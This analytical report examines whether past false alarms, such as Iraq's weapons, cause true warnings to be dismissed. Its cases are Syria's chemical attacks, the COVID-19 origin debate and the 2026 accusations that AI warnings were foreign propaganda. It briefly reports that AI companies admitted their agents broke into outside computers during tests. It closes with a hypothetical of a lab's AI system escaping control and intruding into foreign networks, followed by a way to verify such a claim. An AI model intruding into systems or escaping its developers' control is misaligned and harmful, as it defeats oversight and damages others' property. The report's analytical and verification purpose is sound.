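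Cameron also tried to rely on evidence the public could see, citing at least 95 videos and a report from Médecins Sans Frontières that three hospitals had received about 3,600 patients in three hours. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, thought it "highly likely" that the regime was responsible. It pointed to at least 14 earlier, smaller attacks and said the opposition could not have carried out one on this scale. Cameron admitted that nobody could be completely certain.

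UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013) records that David Cameron lost the vote by 285 to 272. People often say that Parliament disbelieved a true warning because of the earlier false claims about Iraq's weapons, which is partly right.

Some MPs did have doubts about the facts. Peter Bone, a Conservative, said there seemed to be no logic in Assad's using gas, and Cameron agreed that the intelligence committee had the greatest difficulty with motive. On the eve of the vote, Liberal Democrat MPs doubted that the evidence justified an intervention (Kaarbo and Kenealy, 2016, *Precedents, Parliaments, and Foreign Policy*). The Labour opposition insisted in its own motion on a full report from the inspectors. Cameron complained that the motion neither said chemical weapons had caused the deaths nor blamed Assad.

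Most of the objections early in the debate were about the proposed response. Glenda Jackson asked what evidence there was that outside action would stop the attacks. John Baron feared that strikes would escalate the war. Straw quoted an American general's estimate that destroying Syria's chemical arsenal would take thousands of ground troops and cost $1 billion a month. An MP could fully accept the intelligence assessment and still share these worries. The Labour motion, which lost by 332 votes to 220, also left open the use of force, so Kaarbo and Kenealy point out that the vast majority of MPs voted for a motion that kept that option. They are unlikely to have done so if they thought the attack was invented.

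Part of the difficulty is that "Iraq" stood for two lessons: that governments exaggerate intelligence about weapons, and that wars in the Middle East go badly. The first is a reason to doubt a warning, and the second is a reason to expect more harm from acting on it. David Lammy, a Labour MP, was drawing the second lesson when he said that Iraq had shown how badly liberal intervention can fail, and that lesson would have been just as sound if the weapons had existed.

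In *UK intervention in Syria*, the political scientist James Strong analyses MPs' speeches and finds that those who mentioned Iraq in 2013 were more likely than average to vote against Cameron. This is the closest thing to a measurement in any of these cases, but MPs who had already decided to vote no would also have found Iraq a useful argument, and the count does not separate the two lessons. *Interpreting the Syria vote* (2015), Strong's close reading of the same debate, concludes that many of the doubts about humanitarian intervention were based on bad memories of Iraq. It also finds that MPs argued about the United Nations and resented what they saw as an American timetable.

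The government also lost the 2013 Syria vote for more ordinary reasons. Kaarbo and Kenealy count 30 Conservative rebels, many of them long-standing critics of Cameron, and say that only 31 of the 57 Liberal Democrat MPs supported the motion, although their party was in the government. Party managers had done little to win over waverers. Gaskarth, in *The fiasco of the 2013 Syria votes*, points to a longer decline in cooperation between the parties on foreign policy.

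If seven MPs had switched sides, Cameron would have won. The Iraq intelligence could therefore have decided the vote even if it swayed only a few MPs, but so could bad party management.

Five years later the effect seems to have faded. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, Theresa May's government joined strikes much like those Cameron had proposed. She did not ask Parliament first, but she won the votes her opponents forced afterwards. By Strong's count, the share of speeches mentioning Iraq had nearly halved. Of the Conservative and Northern Irish unionist MPs who had opposed Cameron or abstained, 56 supported May, while only 13 MPs who had supported Cameron did not support her. Strong thinks many MPs had come to worry more about being too cautious because of Iraq than about repeating it. But the Assad government had carried out more attacks by then, and it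 is easier to approve an operation that has already ended without disaster.

It is also unclear whether the 2013 vote did any harm. After Obama postponed his strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, to avoid an attack, and gave up the chemicals it declared. Strikes would probably not have removed as many, but Syria failed to declare some of its chemicals.

### "Staged" attacks

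Russia, Assad's main ally, rejected the facts. In September 2013 Vladimir Putin wrote in an American newspaper that poison gas had been used in Syria, but probably by rebels hoping to provoke foreign intervention. When sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017, Assad called the story a fabrication, and Putin said it reminded him of the American claims about Iraq in 2003. After the Douma attack, Russian officials said that Britain had helped to stage it. International investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for the Khan Sheikhoun and Douma attacks.

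Putin cited the earlier false alarm over Iraq as a reason to dismiss a true warning. But Russia was defending an ally and would almost certainly have denied the charge even if the Iraq war had never happened, so Putin was probably using Iraq to support a position he already held.

Doubters without a stake in the matter are better evidence. The Pandora Report criticises Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, for refusing to accept that Assad's air force had bombed Khan Sheikhoun with sarin. In 2019, when she was running for president, she was asked about Assad's chemical attacks and said that she had served in a war launched on the basis of lies and had a duty to be sceptical. Her best argument therefore depended on the claims about Iraq having been false. She had other reasons to resist the charge, because she had campaigned for years against American efforts to overthrow Assad, but she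 cited the earlier falsehood herself and nothing suggests that she was insincere.

### What Syria had hidden

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. From 2014 it reported gaps in Syria's declaration and said it could not treat the declaration as complete. This warning was separate from the allegations about particular attacks, and the OPCW had not made the claims about Iraq.

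Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors search. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that a team sent in early May 2026 found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026) gives the Syrian count as 54 aerial bombs like those used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 rockets like those used at Ghouta. (The Pandora Report instead links the bombs to Khan Sheikhoun, which was attacked within days of Latamneh, possibly with the same model of bomb.) According to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026), searchers also found sarin ingredients and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces are known to have used in making sarin, and the authorities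 detained 18 people.

The rockets found in 2026 show that Assad's government had kept an undeclared stock of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. That makes it harder to argue that rebels built the Ghouta rockets to frame him, though it does not show who fired them. Syria's new rulers fought Assad and gain from proving him guilty, so their word alone would be weak evidence, but OPCW inspectors were also there.

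Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* quotes Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, as saying that the find confirmed what his staff had been saying since 2014. But according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Russia's delegate told a Security Council meeting in June that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", and objected to how quickly it seemed to be assigning blame.

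Most governments already believed the OPCW in 2021, when the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended several of Syria's rights, partly because Syria had not resolved the gaps in its chemical weapons declaration. The main government that rejected the OPCW's warnings was Russia, which had been protecting Assad. This suggests that the Iraq claims did not damage trust in every warning about chemical weapons.

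The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August 2026, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said a team had just identified what looked like more production equipment, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. There is probably more to find. Assad's government declared 26 sites, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and the OPCW suspects more than 100 others. It is also waiting for Syria to explain how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

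### The origin of COVID-19

There is plenty of evidence about why people dismissed the warning that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but no agreement on whether the warning was true. The first known cases appeared in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, so an accident there was worth investigating from the start. But "lab leak" soon came to cover several claims. Some people meant that a natural virus had escaped, others that scientists had modified a virus that then escaped, and a few that China had built a weapon. The weapon claim had no good evidence behind it and made the other two easier to ridicule.

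The Chinese and American governments each used the question of where Covid-19 came from against the other. In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, suggested that the US army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Chinese officials and state media later demanded an investigation of Fort Detrick, the US army base that the KGB had falsely blamed for AIDS. American regulators had suspended some laboratory work there in 2019 over safety failings, but nobody has produced evidence connecting the laboratory with the pandemic. In spring 2020 Donald Trump and his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, claimed to have seen strong evidence that the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but they did not publish it.

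Many scientists were already hostile to the idea. In February 2020, 27 of them signed a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. The letter did not mention that its organiser, Peter Daszak, headed a group that had paid for research at the Wuhan institute. Trump's and Pompeo's claims came too late to explain the letter, but they do seem to have discouraged people from speaking up afterwards. Alina Chan, a biologist who wanted the question investigated, said in 2021 that scientists had kept quiet because they feared being associated with Trump and becoming a tool for racists. Morris's model of the honest adviser predicts this kind of silence.

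Distrusting Trump was reasonable, but his motive for blaming China was not evidence against a lab leak. Many virologists doubted a leak for scientific reasons, because the first SARS virus and many others had reached people through animals.

The accusations' effect on the inquiry in China is harder to judge. A joint team from the World Health Organization (WHO) and China visited Wuhan in early 2021 and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that this needed more investigation. In July China rejected his plan for a second phase that included laboratory audits. Chinese officials said that the Americans had politicised the search, and they were partly right. But China had restricted information about the outbreak from its first weeks, before Washington had accused it of anything. The accusations gave China a better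 excuse for withholding information, but may have changed little else.

Official opinion on the origin of COVID-19 is still divided. In their 2023 summary, most of the American intelligence agencies that took a position leaned towards natural infection with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy with low confidence. The CIA joined them in January 2025, also with low confidence, meaning it considered its evidence thin. The WHO's advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the evidence it had seen pointed to animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it asked for.

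In June 2026, days after her slides about laboratories in Ukraine, Gabbard released nearly 400 pages of records on the origin of COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* describes the most important of them, a May 2020 report by the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its analysts wrote that everything needed for an accidental release of a modified virus had been present in Wuhan in 2019. They gave equal weight to three explanations: a modified virus that escaped, a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory, and natural spread from animals.

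If equal weight means equal probability, the analysts thought there was a two-in-three chance that a laboratory accident of one kind or the other was the cause. That is surprisingly high for an official document of that date, when many commentators were treating the idea as absurd. But the report did not conclude that an accident had happened. A leak was possible at a laboratory that had the viruses, the methods and some safety failures, but plenty of laboratories meet such conditions every year without starting a pandemic. In the released emails, one analyst wanted "a very high threshold" before anyone blamed an experiment, while insisting that the possibility deserved rigorous scrutiny.

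The Livermore report appears to be one that CIA officer James Erdman described to a Senate committee in May. Erdman said the public assessments of 2020 had left it out, and that CIA managers had repeatedly changed or buried their own analysts' conclusion that a leak was likely. The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater". Erdman also said he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up.

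Gabbard's press release went further, accusing Anthony Fauci, a former senior American health official, of manipulating the assessments and lying to Congress. U.S. Right to Know, which has sued for years to get records on a possible laboratory origin published, had reason to welcome these accusations, but it says the documents do not appear to support them. The documents show officials discussing Fauci, hearing his views, and in 2021 deciding not to ask him to review an assessment because people would see a conflict of interest.

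### Ranking the cases

| Case, strongest support first | Was the warning true? | Did doubters cite an earlier falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian sarin attacks, 2013 and 2017 | Yes | Yes, Iraq, often and by name |
| COVID-19 laboratory leak | Unknown | Partly; they distrusted the accuser |
| Sverdlovsk | Yes | No direct evidence |
| Syria's hidden stockpile | Yes | Russia attacked the OPCW's own record |

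Syria is the first case here because the earlier false claims, about Iraq, concerned the same kind of weapon, and people who doubted the warning about Syria cited them. The Iraq claims also have a rough link to how MPs voted. But the case supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw. The Iraq claims made Parliament more cautious about acting on a warning that most MPs seem to have accepted, and they gave people who rejected the warning outright a persuasive argument.

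COVID-19 is better evidence about behaviour than Sverdlovsk, because at least one scientist explained why colleagues had held back from discussing a possible lab leak. But it is an example of a dismissed true warning only if the leak happened, and the colleagues held back more because they feared being associated with others who supported the idea than because of any earlier false alarm.

The mistaken yellow rain charge came too late to have caused the early doubts about Sverdlovsk. It could have contributed to the later ones, but the doubters had enough other reasons. If it did contribute, Sverdlovsk would be the most interesting case, because a mistaken charge would have protected a state that was actually breaking the treaty.

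The warning about Syria's hidden stockpile is weak evidence against the claim that earlier false warnings cause true ones to be dismissed. Eleven years after the Iraq war began, the OPCW started telling governments that another Middle Eastern dictator, Bashar al-Assad, was hiding chemical weapons, and most of them believed it. Of these warnings, this one comes closest to testing the fourth loss of trust, in which other people's falsehoods damage trust in a source with a clean record.

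## Who is calling warnings about AI propaganda, and on what evidence?

In 2026 prominent Americans began calling warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) Chinese propaganda, while Chinese state media called American warnings about AI a plot to hold China back. Each side could cite a real campaign in the other country whose backers had hidden their involvement. Those campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, jobs and personal data, but people went on to dismiss the far graver warning that AI could cause a catastrophe as well.

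### The accounts OpenAI banned

Companies train and run AI systems in data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity. Many Americans do not want one near them. On 10 June 2026 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that people probably based in China had used ChatGPT to join the argument over data centres while posing as Americans.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company had banned. Much of the evidence is what the users typed. They wrote in Simplified Chinese, asked for posts in English, and disguised their location because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

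OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users asked for short comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising household bills. One request drew on a real regional newspaper's report about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. Fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter) then posted the results next to links to real news stories.

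The users also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, and OpenAI learned more about them from these than from the posts. They probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. One work report explained how to build believable everyday characters on Facebook, keep spare accounts and avoid detection. Besides its work on data centres, the team tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, and it posed as Chinese immigrants to urge a former police officer in the United States to talk about America's failings.

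The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and what it presented as an American bid to dominate technology. The users asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump and left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI thinks the same network included X accounts whose supposed owners complained that their ChatGPT data had leaked. The company says there was no such leak, but it would probably say so either way. The accounts themselves are better evidence of a hoax, because they were new, had few or no followers and told variations of one story.

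Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the activity. OpenAI put it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far they spread. That category means the activity stayed on one platform and nobody outside the operation picked it up. Most posts drew little or no visible response. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) dates the efforts to late 2025 and early 2026.

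OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if people think that opposition to them is partly foreign. That makes its admission that the campaign failed more credible, though it may also want to play down the campaign's reach because its product helped write the propaganda.

### X's 200 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X said it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* lists invented names such as Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson. These accounts shared news of a 76 per cent price rise at the grid operator PJM Interconnection, along with cartoons about rich companies and poor households.

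X's announcement that it had found a Chinese bot farm was probably not a separate discovery. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that illustrations in X's samples had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, so treating the two announcements as independent confirmation may count the same evidence twice.

X did not explain its method. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X also gave no figures for reach or engagement and did not say what the rest of the bot farm was doing. X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centres, which may be why the company described these 200 accounts and not the other 199,800.

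Outside researchers used to fill such gaps. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes how Twitter once gave her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory the data on networks it had removed. In 2022 the team studied six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's congressional elections. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, of which 84 per cent got no likes, but the most successful tweet drew 31,303 responses. Most of a campaign's posts can therefore go unnoticed while one gets attention, which is why the full data would be useful.

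DiResta has a stake, since political opponents accused her team of censorship and the observatory closed. But her main criticism of X is easy to check against what X published. She also reports that Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found it had essentially no audience.

### State media, fake earthquakes and content farms

Alethea, a company that tracks online threats for businesses, looked at a wider range of sources. Its *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) counts roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, or about four a day. The company used its own monitoring software and decided for itself which activity was "coordinated".

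Four mentions a day across three countries' state media is not a lot for a subject constantly in the American news. Alethea gives no audience figures and no earlier count for comparison. Outlets such as Russia's RT and the English-language China Daily published much of the material openly, so readers could see where it came from. About 46 Chinese articles celebrated China's build-up of computing power while describing the American one as a failure. Alethea thinks these served partly to make Beijing's model look good at home.

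A covert Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 also targeted a data centre under construction in Hrazdan, Armenia, which uses chips from the American company Nvidia. It claimed, on a website imitating the technology news site TechCrunch, that a magnitude-7.4 earthquake would strike Hrazdan within 35 days, and a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards helped to spread the story. Nobody can predict an earthquake that precisely, so this was disinformation about a deadly hazard, though it didn't concern any danger from AI.

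Alethea also found Facebook groups with names like "Life in Oklahoma" that people in Bangladesh ran anonymously, and TikTok accounts with nearly identical AI-narrated videos about data centres. The videos followed the pattern of content farms, which publish whatever attracts clicks, so some of the people behind them may have wanted only money. Alethea's analysis ends by offering its services to companies that face local opposition. It also includes the comic strip that OpenAI had already exposed, so three reports share this piece of evidence.

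In a more recent investigation, published on 30 October 2026, the analysis firm Graphika described three sets of X accounts that it linked to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network. Graphika's *The #Americans* explains that the operators posed as American voters before the November congressional elections and gave themselves away partly by using punctuation typical of Chinese keyboards. The main themes were American politics and whether the elections were honest, and AI was not a focus of the investigation. The operators seem to have bought or hijacked a Philippine culture account, and an account with more than 200,000 followers gave them a larger audience than most of their fake personas had. Even so, most engagement came from inside the networks.

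| Report | What it counted | Main subjects | Known audience | Reporter's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Two groups of ChatGPT accounts | Power bills, tariffs, a supposed data leak | Little or none | Needs data centres and was a target |
| Alethea, July | About 700 state-media mentions, plus covert posts | Data centres | Not given | Sells monitoring |
| X, August | About 200 accounts out of 200,000 | Power bills, strain on the grid | Not given by X; almost none, according to Linvill | Owner's AI businesses need data centres |
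| Graphika, October | Three sets of X accounts | US politics and elections | Mostly the networks themselves | Sells monitoring |

### Did anyone promote fear of an AI catastrophe?

None of these reports documents a covert foreign campaign to convince Americans that AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest example is an article in a Chinese state outlet that, according to Alethea, described AI development as a threat to Americans' physical and financial well-being. The article was published with satellite images of a data centre in Gainesville, Virginia. Portal Kombat, a Russian-linked network of websites, used the slogan "Data Centers against Humanity", but it complained about water and electricity. Some Iranian media called the building programme a reckless race between great powers.

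In April, Medvedev claimed that American-run laboratories were using AI to develop germs faster. The charge was about mass death, but he was accusing the laboratories, not arguing that anyone should slow AI down.

A campaign about catastrophe could exist without appearing in these reports, because they were not designed to find one. Alethea was tracking data centres, and X disclosed only the part of the bot farm that posted about AI and energy. OpenAI can see only users of its own products, and it has reported that China's strategy for such operations favours AI models that run on the operators' own computers. China might be secretly spreading fear of an AI catastrophe, but nothing published so far shows it.

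Evidence about whether data centres raise household bills is of very little use in judging whether AI could kill large numbers of people, and vice versa. The effect on bills depends on grid prices and on who pays for new power lines and power stations, while the risk of mass deaths depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. A fake account that complains about electricity bills therefore has no bearing on whether AI could kill large numbers of people.

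The fake accounts don't show whether data centres raise electricity bills, since their operators would have blamed data centres whether or not bills were rising. The news stories they linked to are better evidence because real reporters wrote them. Engadget cites a Goldman Sachs figure that electricity prices in February 2026 were 6.9 per cent higher than a year earlier. This figure shows that prices rose, but not how much of the rise data centres caused.

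### How opposition became a "psy-op"

Accusations against China came before most of the evidence. In mid-May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a non-profit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry, claimed that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists allegedly backed by China were working together against data centres. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found that the institute offered little direct evidence of a campaign or its effects. By 5 June, AI industry groups were also blaming China, as Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported. OpenAI published its findings five days later.

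Republicans on a U.S. House committee wrote to the FBI and White House advisers in June to request a briefing on foreign propaganda against American AI. They cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute, according to a WIRED article, *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. They also cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. That figure measures how successful the opposition has been but doesn't show how much of it was foreign.

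In July Trump said that other countries were paying for "propaganda" to slow America down. When X published its finding the following month, *Trump Called It* (2026), on the conservative site RedState, said he had been right. It first gave the figure of 200,000 accounts, then said that hundreds of them had posted about AI. DiResta complains that politicians were already talking as if all 200,000 had been attacking data centres.

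In September the accusation moved on to people who warn about AI itself. The popular term was "psy-op", short for psychological operation, which is military language for an effort to influence foreigners' emotions and behaviour. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, collected the main examples:

- Elon Musk used the term for a widely shared post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. (NDTV reported that Coxon left with a warning that AI could kill all humans.)
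- David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, argued that China has no "doomer" groups calling for a pause in AI, and treated this as a sign that someone had manufactured the American ones.
- Trump wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and said that only China was happy about it.

The summer's findings could not have supported Musk's claim. OpenAI, Alethea and X had all published them before Coxon resigned, and they concerned invented people. Coxon is a real person who had worked at a leading AI company. He could still have been wrong about the danger or had motives he did not mention, but calling his post a psy-op does not show either.

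Sacks's argument is more interesting because it appeals to something people can observe, the absence of such groups in China. Even if he is right that there are none, Siegel notes that the Chinese authorities shape public debate from above far more than American ones do, so a Chinese campaign for a pause would have trouble forming even if many Chinese engineers were frightened. We would therefore expect to see no Chinese groups whether the American ones were genuine or manufactured, which makes their absence almost no evidence either way.

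Trump presented doubts about a building in Ohio and doubts about uncontrollable machines as parts of the same plot. He may well be right that these doubts please China, since a slower America would help it catch up. But many things that please a rival have local causes, so the benefit doesn't prove foreign control. Failed Soviet harvests benefited the United States, for example, but that doesn't prove the CIA caused them.

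American presidents have made this kind of charge before. Siegel recalls that in October 1982 Ronald Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals, though he granted that many of its supporters were sincere. There was some truth in this, since the World Peace Council, the Soviet front that had set up Needham's commission in Korea, funded some Western peace groups. Yet the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Soviet agents had no significant influence on the freeze movement. The groups that took Soviet money deserved to be exposed, but that was no reason to stop listening to everyone else who feared a nuclear war.

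### Opponents who are not Chinese

Critics of the psyop charge mostly reply that ordinary Americans had their own reasons to object. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who once worked for Twitter, told Axios that if Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, could agree on something, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop".

Opinion polls support him, because posts that almost nobody read cannot explain why so many Americans oppose AI data centres. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, cites a Gallup poll from March in which 71 per cent of Americans, including 63 per cent of Republicans, said they would oppose one where they lived. Only 53 per cent said they would oppose a nuclear power plant. University of Pennsylvania surveys found lower opposition to data centres,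 perhaps because the questions were different, but it rose by 12 points between late winter and early August, to 61 per cent.

A small foreign contribution could still matter in a close local dispute. Alethea worries that a fabricated claim might reach a council meeting before anyone has checked it, even if national polls don't change, but it documents no case where this decided the outcome. Sadek, a Graphika researcher, says in the WIRED article that domestic American actors are leading the online campaign against data centres.

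Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was less cautious. Roth quotes him telling Fox Business that "some of this propaganda is being effective" in building opposition. That might be true in some places, but the published measurements are evidence against it.

Roth worries more that people will use Alethea's findings to discredit all criticism of AI. He points out that Alethea showed no evidence of foreign support for other complaints, such as the claim that AI worsens inequality. He wrote this in July, about two months before Musk and Sacks made their remarks, and he anticipated the leap from data centres to AI in general quite well. He also expects critics to censor themselves for fear of being called foreign agents, which is plausible, but he names nobody who has done so.

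Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, also called the resistance to data centres "organic" and dismissed OpenAI's report, according to Alethea. Alethea says Rybar has itself used ChatGPT in influence operations. Rybar's statement about the resistance was largely correct, but an American who makes the same point about local opposition now risks sounding like a Russian propagandist, even though the polls support it regardless of what Rybar said.

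### Paying Americans to fear Chinese AI

Americans with an interest in AI were also running a campaign without making clear who backed it. In early May, the WIRED reporter Taylor Lorenz reported that the non-profit Build American AI was paying social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises her findings. The influencers first posted cheerful videos about family life and productivity that praised American AI. Marketing agencies then asked for videos warning that Chinese progress threatened American jobs, data privacy and national security.

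The agencies suggested scripts that a creator could work into a video about cooking or caring for children. Some offered several thousand dollars per video. Some creators took the money, and others refused because they disliked the emphasis on China. A few posts carried an advertising label, but viewers could not always learn who had paid. The campaign was less deceptive than a bot farm of invented Americans, because the influencers were real people and some disclosed that they were advertising. Where creators concealed the source of the money, it still fits the definition of an influence operation.

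Build American AI has ties to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group with wealthy backers in the technology industry. They include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*. People's Daily is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and not a neutral source, but like IBTimes UK it relied on WIRED's reporting. An OpenAI founder was helping to fund a group tied to one concealed campaign a month before OpenAI exposed another. This doesn't make OpenAI's report on Chinese accounts less accurate, but it weakens the company's position when it criticizes others for hiding their sponsors.

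The influencers' claim about China may also be partly true. China is a serious competitor in AI, and a person could reasonably worry about what a foreign company does with their data, but paying influencers to say so adds no evidence.

### How Beijing uses the same argument

People's Daily treated American warnings about Chinese AI the way Trump's supporters treated American protests, by starting with a real case and generalizing from it. It was right about the paid influencers, but it then presented them as the public-facing part of a larger official effort to exaggerate the danger of Chinese AI. It included three other things in that effort: the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, a congressional hearing about Chinese robots and AI, and a government evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

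Readers of an intelligence assessment have to trust people who cannot show all their evidence, so the writers' motives matter a good deal. By contrast, other laboratories can repeat a test of an AI model if the model is available to them. If the American testers exaggerated, Chinese engineers could show it with their own results. People's Daily instead objected that the evaluation served American industry and export controls, which may be true but does not show that any of the measurements were wrong.

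The newspaper has a better point about selectiveness. It says that Americans amplify the Chinese threat while saying little about their own companies' privacy failings, market power and military work. According to Siegel, a 30 August commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster similarly argued that other countries would not believe in American efforts to restrain dangerous AI abroad while American companies escaped real scrutiny at home. A warning is more persuasive when the person giving it accepts the same limits, and that applies to American officials trying to convince Beijing.

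Chinese criticism sharpened in September after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. The state-owned Global Times accused the American "tech right" of secretly trying to curb China through technical barriers and control of the rules. Asked about Amodei's concerns, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering".

In the same month, Trump's allies said that calls to slow AI served China, and Beijing said they served the United States. A slowdown might help one of the two, depending on its terms. But several AI companies had meanwhile admitted that their own agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. That evidence would be worth examining whichever country it helped.

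Beijing's public hostility to talk of an AI slowdown makes a secret Chinese campaign for one seem less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Governments sometimes publicly disown claims that their agents are secretly promoting, as East Germany seems to have done with Segal's AIDS theory.

### Who has lost whose trust?

Chinese outlets treat American warnings as self-interested, and American politicians treat warnings that might help China the same way. Siegel cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who thinks each side tends to see one grand conspiracy in the other's many conflicting voices. But she notes that this habit is older than the argument about AI. It would be hard to show that the campaigns of 2026 made it worse. People's Daily would probably have rejected the American threat assessment even if nobody had paid an influencer.

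The Chinese posts accused American technology companies, and the polls show that many Americans have turned against those companies' data centres. Chinese fake accounts are a poor explanation for this loss of goodwill.

The dispute about AI has no equivalent of the Biological Weapons Convention's formal meetings, so people do not yet have much trust in a forum to lose. Siegel argues that the public also has no agreed source of facts independent of the companies. People who want to check a frightening claim must often start with what a company has chosen to publish about itself.

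A loss of trust in all AI warnings, whoever gives them, is still mainly feared rather than shown. Musk's remark about Coxon comes closest to showing it, because he applied to an American insider a phrase that people had been using about Chinese bots. But one man's insult doesn't measure public opinion, and the August surveys were too early to show the effect of the September accusations. The surveys also asked about data centres, which people can oppose without believing that AI might kill anyone.

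The experiments on politicians who falsely called real scandals misinformation suggest that calling AI warnings propaganda could discredit them, at least among people who already like the accuser. Researchers could test this by showing one group of Americans the claim that China is behind AI warnings, then giving that group and a control group the same warning from a scientist with no Chinese connection. If the first group believed the scientist less, the accusation would have reduced trust in a warning that had nothing to do with the bots.

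## Could a government misuse an AI alarm, and how could others test it?

The accusations of 2026 were mostly about who was behind AI warnings. A government could also use an AI warning as a weapons-hazard allegation, by claiming that a rival's laboratory has lost control of a dangerous system. No government is known to have made that claim and demanded that the laboratory close, so the case below is hypothetical.

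### A hypothetical accusation

State A announces that a laboratory in state B has lost control of an AI system, meaning that the system is doing things its developers did not authorise and that they cannot reliably stop it. A says the system has broken into computers in several countries and demands that B shut the laboratory down. A and B compete in AI. State C trades with both and has a few days to decide what to do.

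A's best evidence would come from its own computers, where it could show when something broke in, what it touched and where the traffic came from. That would prove an intrusion but not a loss of control. Someone renting B's model through an ordinary account could have directed it against those computers, and so could A's own intelligence service, much as Soviet advisers and North Koreans prepared false infection sites during the Korean War. A might have a source inside the laboratory but would not want to expose that person. It could also quote the laboratory's published accounts of systems misbehaving in tests, but even if they were all true, they would prove nothing about the present charge.

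B could say that there was no break-in, the system belonged to somebody else, a person was directing it, or the laboratory had already stopped it. If the charge is true, B may move from one denial to the next as evidence comes out. If it is false, B has to show that no copy of the system is running unsupervised anywhere, which is nearly impossible. B's government knows only what the laboratory has told it, so its first denial could be honest but wrong.

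C has no right to enter the laboratory, but it could still check several things:

| What C could check | If the charge is true | If the charge is false |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computers | Perhaps traces like those A describes | No traces, or traces that somebody planted |
| A's original records | They match records that network companies elsewhere kept | Only A's copies exist, or the times do not match |
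| The laboratory's behaviour | Sudden halts and urgent warnings to customers | Normal work, or a short pause to investigate |
| Outside evaluators in the laboratory | They confirm the incident, or say the laboratory has shut them out | They have found nothing and can say how much they were able to see |
| A's precautions at home | A has warned its own hospitals and banks | A has done little except make speeches |

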